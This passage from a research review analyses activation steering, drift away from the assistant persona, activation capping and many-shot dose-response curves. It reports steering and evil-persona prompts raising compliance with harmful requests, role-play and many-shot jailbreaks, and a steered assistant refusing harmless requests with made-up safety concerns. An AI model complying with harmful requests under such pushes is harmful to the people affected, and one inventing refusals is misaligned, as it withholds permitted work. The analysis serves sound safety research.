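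Scores for other traits varied less. Zeng and colleagues kept individual scores for 22 of the 53 traits, and the standard deviation within a single setting averaged 12 without steering and 17 at a coefficient of 2.5. Replies therefore became somewhat less alike as the coefficient rose, but the average includes layers where steering did little, so it can't show whether a typical trait passes through blends.

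| Sweep | Models | Coefficients | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues, 6 traits | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Positive and negative | Averages over five runs |
| Tang and colleagues, 2 traits | Two Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 to 3, subtracted | Single runs without intervals |
| Bas and Novak, 50 behaviours | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 20 | Means |
| *The Steerable Self*, Big Five | Small Llama models | Positive and negative | Means |
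| Sun and Zhang, altruism | Qwen2.5-7B | −5 to 5 | Means |
| Zeng and colleagues, 53 traits | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | 0 to 2.5 | Means, plus standard deviations for 22 traits |

### Side effects on other traits

A vector named after one trait can change others, sometimes by more than the trait itself. Anthropic found that subtracting a trait vector from a fine-tuned model reversed unwanted personality changes but could make the model less capable. It therefore also tried adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards it. Tang and colleagues repeated this at coefficients from 0 to 3, using training data that teaches models to hallucinate. As the coefficient rose, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled in a standard test fell from 72% to 4%, while hallucination was still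 at 77%. Most of this drop came at coefficients of 1.25 or less, where hallucination had barely changed.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes an attempt to find five independent directions for how an AI agent behaves, but steering along them mostly changed one thing, whether the model asked the user or went ahead on its own. The paper notes that this could be an artefact, because all its measures came from the agent's tool use. Either way, a plot of one trait score against the coefficient may miss much of what changes.

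### Why the curve rises, levels off and falls

For a small coefficient, the response should be roughly proportional. If f stands for everything the later layers compute from the activation h, then

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h. Equal steps in α then shift the next-token scores, and so the log-odds between tokens, by about equal amounts. The judge's trait score isn't a log-odds, but over a short range it too will look close to a straight line.

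The curve levels off partly because the score has a maximum. Once nearly every reply shows the trait, stronger steering can raise the log-odds further without changing the score much. Natural traits start close to this point, which would explain some of their apparent resistance. The approximation also gets worse as α grows, because the later layers are nonlinear.

Later layers rescale each activation vector to a standard length before using it, so a large coefficient leaves the original activation with only a small share of the result. If the added vector is g times as long as the original and at right angles to it, the original's share is 1/√(1 + g²), which is 0.96 at g = 0.3, 0.71 at g = 1 and 0.32 at g = 3. The original activation carries information about the question and the reply so far, so losing that information would explain why Bas and Novak saw relevance fall along with coherence.

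The later layers learned to process the activations that occurred in training, and a coefficient of 3 can produce activations that never occurred there. Sun and Zhang attribute the breakdown to this mismatch, following a suggestion by Bigelow and colleagues. The explanation is reasonable, but these sweeps measured the replies and did not test it directly.

Replies can become incoherent over a narrow range of coefficients. When Gilg and colleagues steered every token in Gemma-3-27B, a judge found at most 4% of replies incoherent at coefficients up to 0.05, 11% at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. The judge gave only a pass or a fail, which can make a steady decline look sudden. In a different task, they steered only the part of the prompt that described the options, and about 90% of replies were still coherent at 0.10, so the coefficient at which a model breaks down depends on more than the vector.

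Researchers often leave out the part of the curve where the output degrades. Gilg and colleagues limited the range they plotted after checking coherence, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* excludes settings where the output had degraded. A published curve that levels off and never falls may therefore stop before the coefficients at which it would fall.

### Whether breakdown is a change of persona

At high coefficients, the trait score can fall because the model's output has become meaningless, not because the model has returned to its default persona. A judge scoring replies for evil will give a low score to a string of repeated words as well as to a kind reply. Meaningless text has no consistent traits, values or self-description, so full breakdown is better described as the loss of any persona.

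In Nadaf's steering experiment, few replies were still coherent at a coefficient of 0.50, but most of those were misaligned, so the trait hadn't faded.

Izawa and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the breakdown is separate from the trait. They traced the trait vectors to three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in a single layer. Steering only those heads amplified the trait with much less damage to coherence than steering the whole residual stream. At least some of the incoherence must therefore be a side effect of where the steering is applied, rather than part of how an extremely evil character sounds.

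The model also seems to keep its knowledge. For every trait except hallucination, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU changed by no more than half a percentage point, even at steering strengths where the model's free text had become incoherent. This may be because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, whereas in a long reply the model has to continue from every odd word it has already written.

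Before its text breaks down completely, the model still writes sentences, but its character becomes hard to identify. At large coefficients in either direction, Sun and Zhang saw less varied replies, reasons that didn't match the final choice and occasional switches between English and Chinese. Strong steering towards altruism also made the language grandiose. In a game where the model owes another player an apology, its altruism rating tripled as the coefficient rose from 0 to 5, but the money it offered rose by only half.

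With a forgiveness vector, words and actions came apart even at coefficients of 3 or less. In a game about trusting someone who had broken a promise, the steered model spoke warmly of rebuilding confidence and sent less money than before. A judge who reads the text would call this a more forgiving persona, and the other player probably wouldn't. (Steering can also change who the model claims to be, which is a separate measure again.)

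### The same vector under different personas

Each of these sweeps starts from one character, usually the default assistant. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the starting character matters, using a vector for preference instead of a trait. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, worked out from the choices how much it favoured each task, and found a direction in its activations that predicted these preferences. They then steered the model along that direction, both as the default assistant with no persona prompt and with a prompt telling it to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys other people's suffering.

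Under the evil prompt, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% without steering to 95% at a coefficient of +0.03. The assistant complied with 45% of requests at the same coefficient. On questions inviting self-reflection, the average evilness rating under the evil prompt rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every coefficient, even though it complied with some harmful requests.

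Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies whichever persona is active, but the evil persona was not fully active at the start. Without steering, the evil-prompted model refused the role when asked what makes a meaningful life, called itself a harmless AI assistant and recommended connection and growth. At a coefficient of +0.05, it spoke as Kross and praised betrayals delivered with style. Some of the rise in evilness may therefore come from the model refusing the role less often. The starting average of 3.14 could be a mixture of refusals and thoroughly evil replies, but we can't tell from the mean alone.

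The vector does more than remove refusals. At +0.05 the default assistant sometimes turned down work as beneath it, and at −0.05 it refused harmless requests and made up safety concerns. Steering could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which wouldn't happen if the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

The difference in compliance could arise even if the vector has the same effect in both conditions and only the transition point differs. Suppose the evil prompt raised the initial probability of complying from 0.05% to 1%. A small sample would probably show 0% in both cases. If steering then added 7.5 to the log-odds in each, compliance would reach about 48% for the assistant and 95% for the evil persona, close to what Gilg and colleagues measured. The evilness ratings are harder to explain this way, because the assistant became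 much more compliant without sounding any more evil.

Under either explanation, the coefficient needed to change the model's behaviour depends on the character it starts from. With the evil prompt, compliance passed 50% at a coefficient below +0.03. The assistant's compliance was still just under 50% at +0.03 and, in a related test, reached 65% at +0.05. Above +0.05 its replies began to lose coherence, so its compliance may never reach 95% before the text breaks down.

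## Steering and drift away from the assistant character

Steering can also push a model away from a whole character without specifying a replacement. Lu and colleagues steered three open models away from their default assistant persona: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. As they steered harder, the models replied as other characters more often, and at the highest strengths these characters tended to talk like mystics. The same models moved away from the assistant persona in ordinary conversations without steering, and sometimes moved back.

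### Building the Assistant Axis

To find a direction that leads away from the assistant in general, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, ghost and hive. They collected 1,200 replies per role, using five system prompts and 240 questions, and another 1,200 from the model behaving normally. A judge model rated how fully each reply took on its role. The researchers discarded replies that failed to do so and averaged the activations over the rest to get vectors for each role.

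They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant lay near the consultants, 3% of the way in from the edge of the range. On the other leading components, it lay between 27% and 50% of the way in.

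The Assistant Axis, the vector used in the Alex Carter example, is the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. It points in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Because the role average combines characters as different as ghosts, teenagers and accountants, the reverse direction doesn't point toward any particular one.

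Some of what the axis encodes seems to predate post-training. Adding it to versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pre-trained made them complete "My job is to" more often with a supportive profession, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects and refines an existing character.

### Partial role-play

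The judge also had a category for replies in which the model still identifies as an AI but shows some of the role's attributes, such as an altruistic AI for the role of altruist. If a role had at least ten such replies out of 1,200, Lu and colleagues computed a separate vector from those replies. In total, they computed 377 vectors for Llama and 463 for Qwen. Each role can have at most two vectors, so at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen must have produced both partial and full role-play.

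Partial role-play blends the assistant's identity with another character's traits in one coherent reply. For instance, unsteered Gemma introduced itself as Judge LawBot, an AI that emulates a judge, when told to be a judge. Llama replied that it was a large language model but also an engineer when told to be an engineer.

Ten replies out of 1,200 is less than 1%, so the vector counts show that blends occur for many roles but don't measure how common they are. These blends also came from role prompts alone, so we can't infer from them whether steering a model halfway along the axis produces more blends.

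### What happens as the steering gets stronger

For the steering test, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models typically play these roles while still calling themselves an AI. The team paired four system prompts per role with the five identity questions, for a total of 1,000 combinations. A judge model sorted the replies at each steering strength, mainly into assistant, human, nonhuman and mystical characters.

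The share of replies from characters other than the assistant rose in all three models, but the replacements differed.

| Model | Without steering | Steered away from the assistant | Steered to the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | An AI, sometimes with a name for the role | Mostly nonhuman characters | Theatrical and mystical |
| Qwen 3 32B | Consistently an AI | Mostly humans with invented pasts | Often still human, increasingly mystical |
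| Llama 3.3 70B | An AI, or often already a human | Humans and nonhumans about equally | Theatrical and mystical |

In the role of a planner, Llama gave its name as Ethan Thompson without any steering. Under strong steering, it gave its name as Ka'zion, and its reply described pausing to gaze into the cosmos. As steering increased, Qwen shifted from the assistant to human characters and then to a mystic. A model can therefore pass through a third character between two personas, which a plot of only the assistant replies would not show.

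Steering along the axis also affects how often models help with harmful requests. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, gave Qwen 3 32B a prompt telling it to play a harmful character, followed by harmful requests in nine languages. The model gave useful help with 51% of the requests without steering, 23% at a coefficient of +0.75 towards the assistant and 58% at −0.50 away from it. The log-odds of useful help changed by about 1.7 per unit of coefficient towards the assistant and 0.5 per unit away from it, whereas a single logistic curve would have the same slope in both directions. The prompt may already have produced most of the effect that steering away from the assistant can have, although averaging over many requests and languages can also distort the slope.

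The distance to another persona may also vary with language. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the axis in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine was 0.969 between two separate English versions, 0.911 between the Spanish and English axes, and only 0.378 between the Swahili and English axes. In every other language, the model's default state lay further from the assistant end of the English axis than it did in English, and it generally lay furthest in languages with little text on the web. They suggest that a smaller push might be enough to cause role-play in those languages. But when they simply prompted the model to play roles, it did so fully in 38% of replies in low-resource languages and 82% in high-resource ones. If the model started closer to role-play in low-resource languages, one would expect the opposite, unless it just acts less well in languages it knows less well.

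### What the four categories hide

A mixture of whole characters would make the share of replies in each category change smoothly, but blends of characters could too, because the judge has to put each reply in one category.

An AI that says it is playing a role counts as the assistant, so Judge LawBot and plain Gemma get the same label. If weak steering made the assistant's replies more and more judge-like, the plot would show no change until the model stopped saying it was an AI.

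The boundary between human and mystical characters has a similar problem. Steered away from the assistant, Gemma answered as a psychologist called Dr. Evelyn Veritas, who described truth as "a symphony of contradictions". Her name makes her human under the judge's rules, though she talks like the mystical characters. The mystical replies also keep much of the assigned role. When assigned the role of a courtroom judge, steered Gemma said it was the gavel and went on to talk about precedents and verdicts.

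In these examples, the claimed identity changes from one kind of character to another, while the theatrical style appears across categories. Lu and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. Scoring every reply for both theatrical style and identity would show whether the style increases gradually within each category or appears at the same time as the new character.

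### Drift during conversation

Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, raises the possibility that another character sometimes replaces the assistant during a conversation. To study this, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested model had no system prompt. After each turn, they projected the tested model's average activation onto the axis.

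Coding and writing conversations mostly stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three models drifted away from it, regardless of which model played the user. Gemma, however, also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Some writing conversations also started far from the assistant on the first principal component and moved towards it.

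The published curves average over conversations, so a gradual decline could come from sudden drops at different turns in different conversations. In one individual conversation, a user kept insisting to Qwen that it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first but later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", a reply very different from the usual assistant's. Its projection fell over the conversation as a whole, yet Qwen had not taken a human name or denied being an AI. Asking a drifting model for its name could therefore miss the change.

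### Equal distance, different conduct

The model was more likely to give harmful replies after drifting away from the assistant character, but the projection alone didn't determine its behavior. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The projection after the opening correlated with the rate of harmful replies at r = 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

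Models that were close to the assistant after the opening very rarely gave harmful replies. For models further away, the rate of harmful replies depended on the character. The angel and the demon are at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. A projection on this axis measures how far the model is from the assistant, so it doesn't distinguish between two equally distant personas.

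The researchers also tested whether limiting the distance changes behaviour, using a method called activation capping. With v as a unit vector along the axis and τ as the lowest projection allowed, it changes the activation h to

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of the axis to raise it to τ. Otherwise, it changes nothing. The best settings reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to be a broker who trades in inside information. With capping, Qwen produced another blend, taking on the broker's role but keeping the assistant's values by refusing the unethical requests or suggesting legal alternatives.

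### The latest message and the conversation before it

If drift shows hysteresis, the model's position should depend on the course of the conversation so far as well as on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply on the axis. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

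They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message. This is evidence against the idea that every emotional or philosophical message moves the model a little further and that these steps add up. If so, messages should predict the steps better than they do.

The low R² for the change could arise even if the model's earlier position had no effect on its current one. Suppose the latest message determines 65% of the variation in position, and the rest is noise that is independent from turn to turn. If users changed the subject at random every turn, the latest message would account for about a third of the variation in the change, because the change also depends on the previous position. Users usually stay on a subject, so consecutive messages have similar effects. If the correlation between those effects is 0.5, the figure falls to 12%, close to the 10% that Lu and colleagues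 found.

The analysis doesn't rule out hysteresis either. Users respond to what the model has just said, so their messages carry information about its earlier position. A better test would be to send the same message after two different conversations and compare the replies.

### The Waluigi effect

A well-known argument that predicts strong hysteresis comes from Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect mega post*, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. The essay proposed that training a model to be a good character makes it easier to bring out the opposite character. Nardo also argued that a switch to the villain is hard to reverse, because a villain can pretend to be good, while a good character has no reason to act like a villain. Friendly replies are therefore consistent with both characters, while a hostile reply is consistent only with the villain.

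We can write this as an update to the odds that the model is playing the villain:

new odds = old odds × P(reply | villain) / P(reply | good character)

If the good character never gives hostile replies, the first hostile reply makes the denominator zero. This rules out the good character, and no number of friendly replies can bring it back. Nardo concluded that the villains are attractor states, meaning that conversations end up in them and stay there.

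A commenter called this argument "a bit suspect" and thought it would fail for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. An ideal predictor need not end up with the villain. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability of the villain, and the villain gives a hostile reply 10% of the time. After 20 friendly replies in a row, the probability of the villain falls to 1.3%. Even if a switch to the villain is permanent, only 10% of conversations ever switch when their length is unlimited.

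The shift to the villain is permanent only if the good character never produces a hostile reply, and assistants sometimes do, for instance when a user asks them to write a villain's lines. Suppose the good character gives hostile replies 1% of the time and the villain 10%. One hostile reply then multiplies the odds of the villain by ten, and each friendly reply divides them by 1.1, so about 24 friendly replies would undo one hostile one. The model could therefore return to the good character, but slowly, and a new instruction could speed this up.

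### Direct tests of reversal

In the conversation with the broker, without capping, Qwen started far from the assistant and consistently gave out unethical information. The user then asked a series of ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection returned to the assistant's range. At that point, Lu and colleagues asked for help getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, which all had the same history. The villain persona was evidently not permanent, but a projection in the normal range didn't restore normal behaviour in every run. This is a single conversation, and Qwen might have refused the passport request more often than the earlier requests anyway.

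Models also tend to drift from personas that developers or users assign back to the default. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies of this drift, including one that found significant departure from the instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a gradual return to generic replies as the dialogue gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links drift to attractors, on the view that a model without a human partner converges on the character that training reinforced most. This evidence makes the default assistant at least as plausible an attractor as its opposite.

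In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift in much longer conversations, using 57 real sessions with coding agents. At various points they asked an unrelated question in a copy of the conversation, which they then discarded so that the question couldn't affect the session. They compared the answers with those the models gave after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model might deny having a favourite programming language after the filler, but name Python after the real session. In 17 of 23 models tested on one session, the score for sounding like an assistant fell by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Models still identified themselves as assistants when asked, so this drift is much milder than becoming Alex Carter. Among more recent models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

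The drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Sessions with shuffled contents and sessions on unrelated tasks had a comparable effect, so the order of events seems to matter little. The software sometimes replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, which also made little difference. The average change over 169 replacements was 0.03 points.

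A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought scores back to near the maximum in nearly all models. This result may overstate how easily the drift can be reversed, because the reminder includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which partly supplies the answers to several test questions about preferences. The size of the drift is also uncertain, because judge models from five families gave conflicting results on whether the average score across all sessions had fallen or risen.

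The clearest test of reversal arose from an accident described in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026). After a series of automated check-ins, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul and told its user that Paul was someone else. The software had put Paul's persona in the system prompt when the session began, but left it out whenever the session resumed. Because the earlier conversation stayed in the context, Fraile Navarro could remove and restore the persona instructions while keeping the history.

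None of the 20 sessions with the instructions present on every turn failed, compared with 37 of the 40 without them. The failure rate was no lower after one check-in than after fifteen, so the change didn't build up with repetition.

How agents behaved after their instructions disappeared depended on what had happened just before. When the agent had just had a conversation with a human that included many details of its persona, none of 20 sessions showed confusion about Paul. When a single automated check-in replaced that conversation, eight of ten did. The instructions were absent in both cases, so the history must account for the difference, as hysteresis predicts. However, Fraile Navarro asked agents directly about their identity only in later experiments, where some that seemed normal identified as Claude.

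Restoring the instructions brought Paul back in all ten attempts, and in five out of five when the instructions were removed and restored within one conversation. Talking to the agent worked much less well. When it claimed it couldn't reach the user on Discord, the chat service they were using, a message contradicting this restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. In a larger follow-up, only one of the 18 agents that appeared to have recovered answered as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their instructions.

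Those 17 all claimed to be Paul but also mentioned the underlying model, in one case as "Opus 4.5 under the hood". Four of the 18 recovered agents also mentioned both names, but said they were Claude and that Paul was the bot's name. Fraile Navarro had to add new categories to separate these replies after the people and models coding them disagreed. Both groups had access to information about Paul, but they differed in which name they used for themselves.

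In this experiment, conversation alone rarely dislodged Claude, the ordinary assistant persona. The Waluigi argument's prediction is about a hostile character, so testing it would require repeating the experiment with a villain in place of Paul. Researchers would put the villain in the system prompt, remove the instructions after either hostile or friendly exchanges, and see which character answers.

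## Adding examples to the prompt: dose-response curves and transition points

The instructions that made an agent answer as Paul were either in the prompt or not, so that experiment had no intermediate doses. Examples of a persona's behaviour are easier to vary, because researchers can add them one at a time. Anil and colleagues reported in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that the effect of examples in a prompt follows a power law in their number. Bigelow and colleagues built on this to derive a formula for the probability of a persona after a given number of examples, with or without steering. The formula fits their data closely, but they measured only the probabilities of the words Yes and No, without having the model write replies.

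### Five questionnaires

The Yes/No questions came from five sets of 1,000 statements in a collection by Perez and co-workers (2022). Three sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which psychologists call the dark triad. The other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning.

Bigelow and colleagues chose these personas partly because the full curve fits within 128 shots. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, rarely gives the in-character answer without examples and nearly always gives it by 128 shots. We therefore can't conclude from these five that every persona has an S-shaped curve, because some may need thousands of shots or may never produce mostly in-character answers.

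They tested 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, at each of 33 steering strengths. For every combination, they drew 100 random sequences of shots, added a new question to each, and averaged the probability of the in-character answer. The steering vector was the usual difference of averages, between in-character and out-of-character answers. They added it at layer 12, where it had the most effect.

### From Bayes' rule to a curve

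Let c be the persona that the shots demonstrate, and c′ every other way of answering. By Bayes' rule, which also gave the odds of the villain in the Waluigi argument, the odds of c after the shots x are

P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = P(c) / P(c′) × P(x | c) / P(x | c′)

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which apply before any shots. The second is the evidence, and it compares how probable the shots are under each alternative. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

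log-odds after the shots = log prior odds + log evidence

The logistic function then converts the log-odds into a probability. Bigelow and colleagues call this probability the model's belief in the persona and assume it equals the probability of the in-character answer.

Suppose a narcissist is three times as likely as anyone else to give the answer shown in each shot. For an ideal learner, each shot then multiplies the odds of narcissism by 3, so ten shots multiply them by 3¹⁰. The log-odds rise by 1.1 per shot, and the evidence therefore grows in proportion to the number of shots N.

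Language models learn more slowly than that. According to the power law, the model's loss on the nth example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that example, falls towards a floor as

loss(n) = floor + A / n^α

where A and α are constants. (This α is an exponent between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the steering coefficient, which Bigelow and colleagues write as m.) They add up the part above the floor over all N shots:

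A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A / (1 − α) × N^(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues then discount the ideal learner's evidence so that it grows at the same rate, as γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant. If α is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many shots. They added the discount because earlier experiments had found a power law, not because it follows from Bayes' rule.

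For steering, they assume that a linear classifier could detect the persona from the activation vector h. The classifier computes the log-odds as w·h + k, where w is a direction and k a constant. If w points the same way as the steering vector d, then replacing h with h + md adds a·m to the log-odds, where a = w·d. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* reaches a similar result from a simplified network, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential function of the strength, so the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with the strength.

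The added amount a·m is the same whatever the prompt contains, whereas the effect of a shot depends on the answer in it. A modest answer would lower the odds of narcissism. Because prior odds also don't depend on the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior and shots as evidence. The whole model is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds without steering. A post-trained assistant has a strongly negative b for psychopathy.

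The three terms add up, so the data can't establish which of them should be called the prior. We could call a·m extra evidence, equivalent to a certain number of shots, and every prediction would stay the same. The experiment can, however, test whether the effects of steering and shots add up in log-odds.

### A worked example

Take invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −6 + √N.

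At 16 shots they are −2, which is a probability of 12%. At 36 shots they reach 0, or 50%, and at 64 shots they are 2, or 88%. The transition point is therefore 36 shots. In general, setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds makes them −4 + √N and moves the transition point from 36 shots to 16. Steering that subtracts 2 moves it from 36 to 64. Each additional shot adds less evidence than the one before, so equal steps in steering save different numbers of shots. Going from −2 to 0 saves 28 shots, and going from 0 to +2 saves 20.

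The next table gives the probability of the persona for combinations of the two.

| Steering contribution (a·m) | 0 shots | 4 shots | 16 shots | 36 shots | 64 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| +2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| +4 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The first shot raises the log-odds by a full unit, more than any other shot, while the 36th raises them by less than a tenth of a unit. Yet the first shot raises the probability only from 0.2% to 0.7%.

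### The joint phase diagram

Bigelow and colleagues plot the same kind of grid from real measurements, as a heatmap with shots along one axis and steering strength along the other. A line separates the region where the in-character answer is more probable from the region where it isn't. They call the regions phases and the line a phase boundary, by analogy with ice and water. N* is the number of shots at which the boundary falls for a given steering strength.

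Near the boundary, a modest change in steering or in the number of examples can change most of the answers. In the worked example, moving the steering contribution from −2 to +2 changes about three quarters of the answers at 36 shots and hardly any with no shots. Bigelow and colleagues see this as a safety concern because a long prompt may bring a model close to the boundary without much visible effect, and a few more examples or slightly stronger steering would then change many of its answers.

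In the formula, the probability is continuous everywhere, and the boundary between "phases" is the line where it equals 50%. The language model gives both answers fairly often in a wide band on either side of that line, so the phases are less sharply divided than ice and water, which change from one to the other at a single temperature.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α separately for each persona, using the averages at 29 steering strengths and 25 shot counts. To test the fit, they left out the data for two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted it from the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities, averaged over the five personas, and 0.97 for the transition points. For Qwen 2.5 7B the two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91, and for Gemma 2 9B both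 were 0.97.

Predicting 725 averages this well from four numbers is a good result, but the test is easier than it sounds. The held-out strengths mostly lie between strengths used in the fit, and the fit included every shot count and persona. Many cells also have probabilities close to 0 or 1, which greatly raises the correlation over the whole grid, so any S-shaped surface with its boundary in about the right place would score well. The correlation for the transition points is more informative because those cells can't inflate it.

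Other formulas may fit shot curves about as well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas on small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on artificial sequences. It measured each formula's typical error, as a fraction of the average probability, when the formula was fitted to the whole curve and when it predicted the rest of the curve from the first 5%.

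| Formula | Error on the whole curve | Error when predicting the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic in log N | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |

The formulas fit the whole curve about equally well, but the Bayesian one predicts best, which is some evidence in its favour, at least for these small models. In this formula, every shot adds the same amount to the log-odds between the competing patterns, and a fitted constant adjusts for how informative the shots are. Bigelow and colleagues use a Bayesian formula in which evidence accumulates differently, and each formula fits the data it was made for.

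Arora and colleagues also fitted their formula to real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with and without post-training. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour (a lower b), but the model picked up the behaviour from examples as readily as before (an unchanged γ). If post-training lowers b from −2 to −6 in the worked example, the transition point moves from 4 shots to 36, which a long enough prompt can still reach.

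### How sudden the change is

Bigelow and colleagues describe the curves as sudden, with behaviour changing slowly at first, then rapidly around the transition point, and then levelling off.

In the worked example, the probability reaches 10% at about 14 shots and 90% at about 67. I would hesitate to call this change sudden, since one more shot at the transition point raises the probability by two percentage points.

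The choice of axis also affects how steep any shot curve looks. The climb from 10% to 90% takes up a third of the width on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 128 shots, and two fifths on a linear axis. Bigelow and colleagues mostly plot against N^(1−α), which is reasonable because the formula is an ordinary logistic curve on that scale.

The same number of shots also affects some models more than others. If γ is 3 instead of 1 in the example, every shot count shrinks by a factor of nine. The transition point falls from 36 shots to 4, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes about six shots. Llama 3.1 70B behaved somewhat like this. It began to match the personas after only a few examples, and the formula still fitted with a correlation of 0.98. Testing such a model at only 0, 10 and 100 shots would make the change look abrupt.

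The Yes/No format doesn't allow a blended answer, and it makes the 50% at the transition point ambiguous. The model may be undecided on every question, or it may be sure of the in-character answer on half of them and the opposite answer on the rest. It may also say Yes to everything, which is the in-character answer half the time. Plotting the statements whose in-character answer is Yes separately from those whose answer is No would at least reveal whether the model always says Yes.

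Averaging can also hide steeper changes. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 sequences, and they note that the formula fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. Suppose the offset b varies between questions with a standard deviation of 3, because the model is much less likely to endorse some statements than others. The curve for a single question would then still be smooth, but about twice as steep at its transition point as the average curve.

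### Where the formula stops working

For the dark triad personas, the formula held for steering strengths between −3 and 3, and for the two nihilist ones between −1.5 and 1.5. Beyond that range, the average probability of the in-character answer drifted towards 50%, even after many shots that should have pinned it near 100%. This resembles the breakdown of text at high coefficients, but with only two possible answers a broken model just looks undecided. (It might also be saying Yes to everything, as before.)

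Narcissism was the exception among the five. Steering affected it less, its transition point came later, and the pattern broke only under stronger steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism statements carry a weaker signal, which would make both shots and steering less effective.

They also suggest that the model may represent the persona along a straight line only within a limited region of activation space. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found curved representations in a simpler setting, where Llama 3.2 inferred the mean and spread of a set of numbers from samples in its prompt. Pushing activations far enough along a straight line will move them off a curved surface. It is still unknown whether personas lie on such surfaces, since the study only tested numbers.

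The effect of steering also depends on the model and the layer. Steering had no clear effect on the behaviour of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and in the models where it worked, it usually worked at one or a few layers. Bigelow and colleagues can't say whether Phi-4-mini represents these personas differently or whether their method of building the vectors failed to find them. Building the vectors from prompts with many examples didn't help in Llama, where they had a weaker effect than vectors of the same length built from a single question.

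A more basic assumption is that evidence adds to whatever the model favoured before. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing how strongly each of nine models preferred one answer to a question over another before and after seeing evidence in the prompt. The models kept between 0.20 and 0.65 of their original preference, whereas simple addition would have preserved all of it. How much they kept also depended on where the evidence came from. One Gemma model kept 0.60 of its preference when a user supplied the evidence and none of it when a tool did.

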